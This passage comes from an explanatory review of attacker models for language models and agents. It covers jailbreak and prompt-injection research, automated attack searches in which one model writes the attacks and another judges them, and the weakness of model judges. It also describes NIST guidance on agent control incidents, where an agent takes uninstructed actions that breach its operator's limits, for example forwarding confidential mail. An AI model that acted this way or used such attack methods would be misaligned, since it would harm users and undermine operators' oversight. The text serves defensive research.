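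Researchers who work on language models regard the norm ball much as Mądry and Kolter did, as a useful minimum and not a realistic limit. Restricting the attacker to small changes made sense for images because the right answer depended on the original image, so replacing a cat with a dog would not show that the model had failed. A language model should never produce certain harmful outputs, whatever the prompt, so there is no original to stay close to. Researchers therefore let the attacker write any prompt, and often let the attacker retrain the model too.

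Solving the problem is harder for language models because text is discrete and gradients are a poor guide to which words to change. Spam filters also dealt with discrete words, but a spammer facing a linear filter could sort them by weight. Rando and colleagues report that people still find better attacks on language models than automated methods do. The survey's second golden rule relies on calculating an attack from a description of the attacker. If Rando and colleagues are right, that step is the weakest part of the model today. But the evidence they cite dates from 2024, and Vassilev and colleagues already describe automatic searches in which one language model writes the attacks and another judges the results. A designer can run such a search without gradients.

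Researchers commonly use another language model to judge whether an output is harmful, which makes evaluation less reliable. If a defence filters outputs with a model similar to the judge, the judge will probably miss the same harmful text as the filter, so the defence can score almost perfectly without being effective. Developers also update commercial models without notice, so a researcher who repeats a test may unknowingly be testing a different model.

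Rando and colleagues check six research areas against a list of seven such difficulties and find that prompt injection has all of them except drawing clear boundaries around the training data. They count defining success among its difficulties, although they write elsewhere in the paper that the goal of a prompt injection is often clear and that researchers can measure success directly. They mention AgentDojo, a test environment that does this for simulated agents with tools. New tasks take a lot of work to add to AgentDojo, and its surroundings are artificial. These limitations are serious, but they are more like ordinary problems in building tests than the lack of a definition of success.

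### The case that things are improving

Rando and colleagues also describe opposing views. One is that the problems only seem harder because researchers have stopped simplifying them. On this view, researchers could still invent toy problems for language models, such as jailbreaks of a fixed length, but have chosen to study real, unlimited attackers. That choice is close to Gilmer and colleagues' 2018 advice and to the survey's first golden rule. This view explains why progress looks slower, but it doesn't show that progress is being made.

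Another view is that preventing jailbreaks should be easier than recognising images. An image classifier must label guacamole correctly and never give that label to a cat, whereas a language model only has to avoid certain outputs altogether. Rando and colleagues answer that an attacker can split a forbidden question into several innocent ones, so it is hard even to define which outputs to forbid.

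The strongest disagreement comes from those who point out that newer models are demonstrably harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true on average, but say that resistance to the best attack has barely improved. The attempts formula shows how both sides can be right. Suppose a developer reduces the success rate of a single attempt from 10% to 1%:

| Attempts | 1 | 10 | 100 | 500 |
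|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, at least one success | 10% | 65% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Newer model, at least one success | 1% | 10% | 63% | 99% |

The improvement helps a lot against an attacker who gets ten attempts but hardly at all against one who gets five hundred. Whether a developer has made progress therefore depends on what the attacker can do, which the capability field describes. A company that can detect and block repeated attempts has good reason to value the newer model. If anyone can download the model and attack it in private, the company can't limit the number of attempts.

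Many developers rely on several layers of defence and keep the details secret. Rando and colleagues concede that this has clearly protected users, but object that it keeps outsiders from testing the system properly. They advise researchers to state whether they are demonstrating a real danger or trying to understand a problem scientifically. In the second case, researchers should pick a narrow problem they can define formally. An engineer who fills in every field of the attacker model for one agent, with a fixed set of tools and a list of forbidden actions, has written much of such a definition.

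### Failures without an attacker

Two surveys from October 2026 show how the scheme changes when systems act in the physical world. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers learned models that predict the results of an agent's actions. It divides such a system into six stages where attacks can enter: observations, memory, prediction, planning, action and feedback. A designer can therefore specify where an attack enters more precisely than by choosing between training data and test data. *SoK* had already followed data from a sensor to an action, but *Towards Safe World Models* also covers the return path, in which the results of an action become new observations and sometimes new training data.

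Wang and colleagues give the example of a robot approaching an obstacle that it can no longer see. If its memory loses the obstacle, the robot predicts a clear path, plans to take it, and may not be able to stop in time. Either an attacker or incomplete data could cause this. They therefore discuss attacks and accidental failures separately, but use the same six stages to trace how either leads to harm.

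*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam et al., 2026) organizes robot safety around constraints, monitoring, recovery and human takeover. These measures respond to what the robot does, whatever the cause. If a gripper closes without holding the cup, the robot has to detect the failure and recover, whether its position estimate was out of date or somebody tampered with its camera. An attacker model helps a designer find tests for such a robot, but it is a poor basis for the whole safety plan because most such failures will not be caused by an attacker.

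US agencies now make a similar distinction for software agents. In January 2026, NIST published a request for information on securing agents, which describes what organisations were already doing (Federal Register, 2026). Some apply least privilege, giving an agent only the permissions that its task requires. Others use an *instruction hierarchy*, in which the model should give more weight to some sources of instructions than to others. Least privilege limits the damage from an injection, while an instruction hierarchy is meant to make the injection fail. NIST received more than 80 substantive replies in March, according to *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026).

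In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends Kurt Gödel's reasoning about incompleteness to AI. NIST says the proof supports a move to continuous monitoring and updating as the security model for AI. That move would give more weight to what Biggio and Roli call reactive defence, though simulated attacks would still be useful for testing the monitors.

Guidance from October 2026 also covers incidents that involve no attacker. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published jointly by NIST, the US National Security Agency and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents with little human supervision. It defines a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions, meaning actions that neither the operator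 nor any adversary directed, that compromise the limits its operator has set. A report on a NIST workshop with over 400 participants, which NIST announced in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), covers misuse, malfunction and unintended actions as well as attacks.

The attacker model applies when an agent forwards confidential mail because a stranger's message told it to. If the agent does this against its operator's rules without anyone telling it to, there is no attacker to describe. A designer could try to fill in the model's fields for the agent itself. Its capability is its list of permissions, and its knowledge is whatever it can read, possibly including how its operator monitors it. The goal is harder to fill in because nobody has stated one, and without a goal there is no objective to maximize. Operators can still follow most of the ten practices that NIST, NSA and CISA recommend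 without knowing what the agent was trying to do. For example, they can restrict the agent, watch for unexpected activity, shut it down, and check its containment before restarting it.
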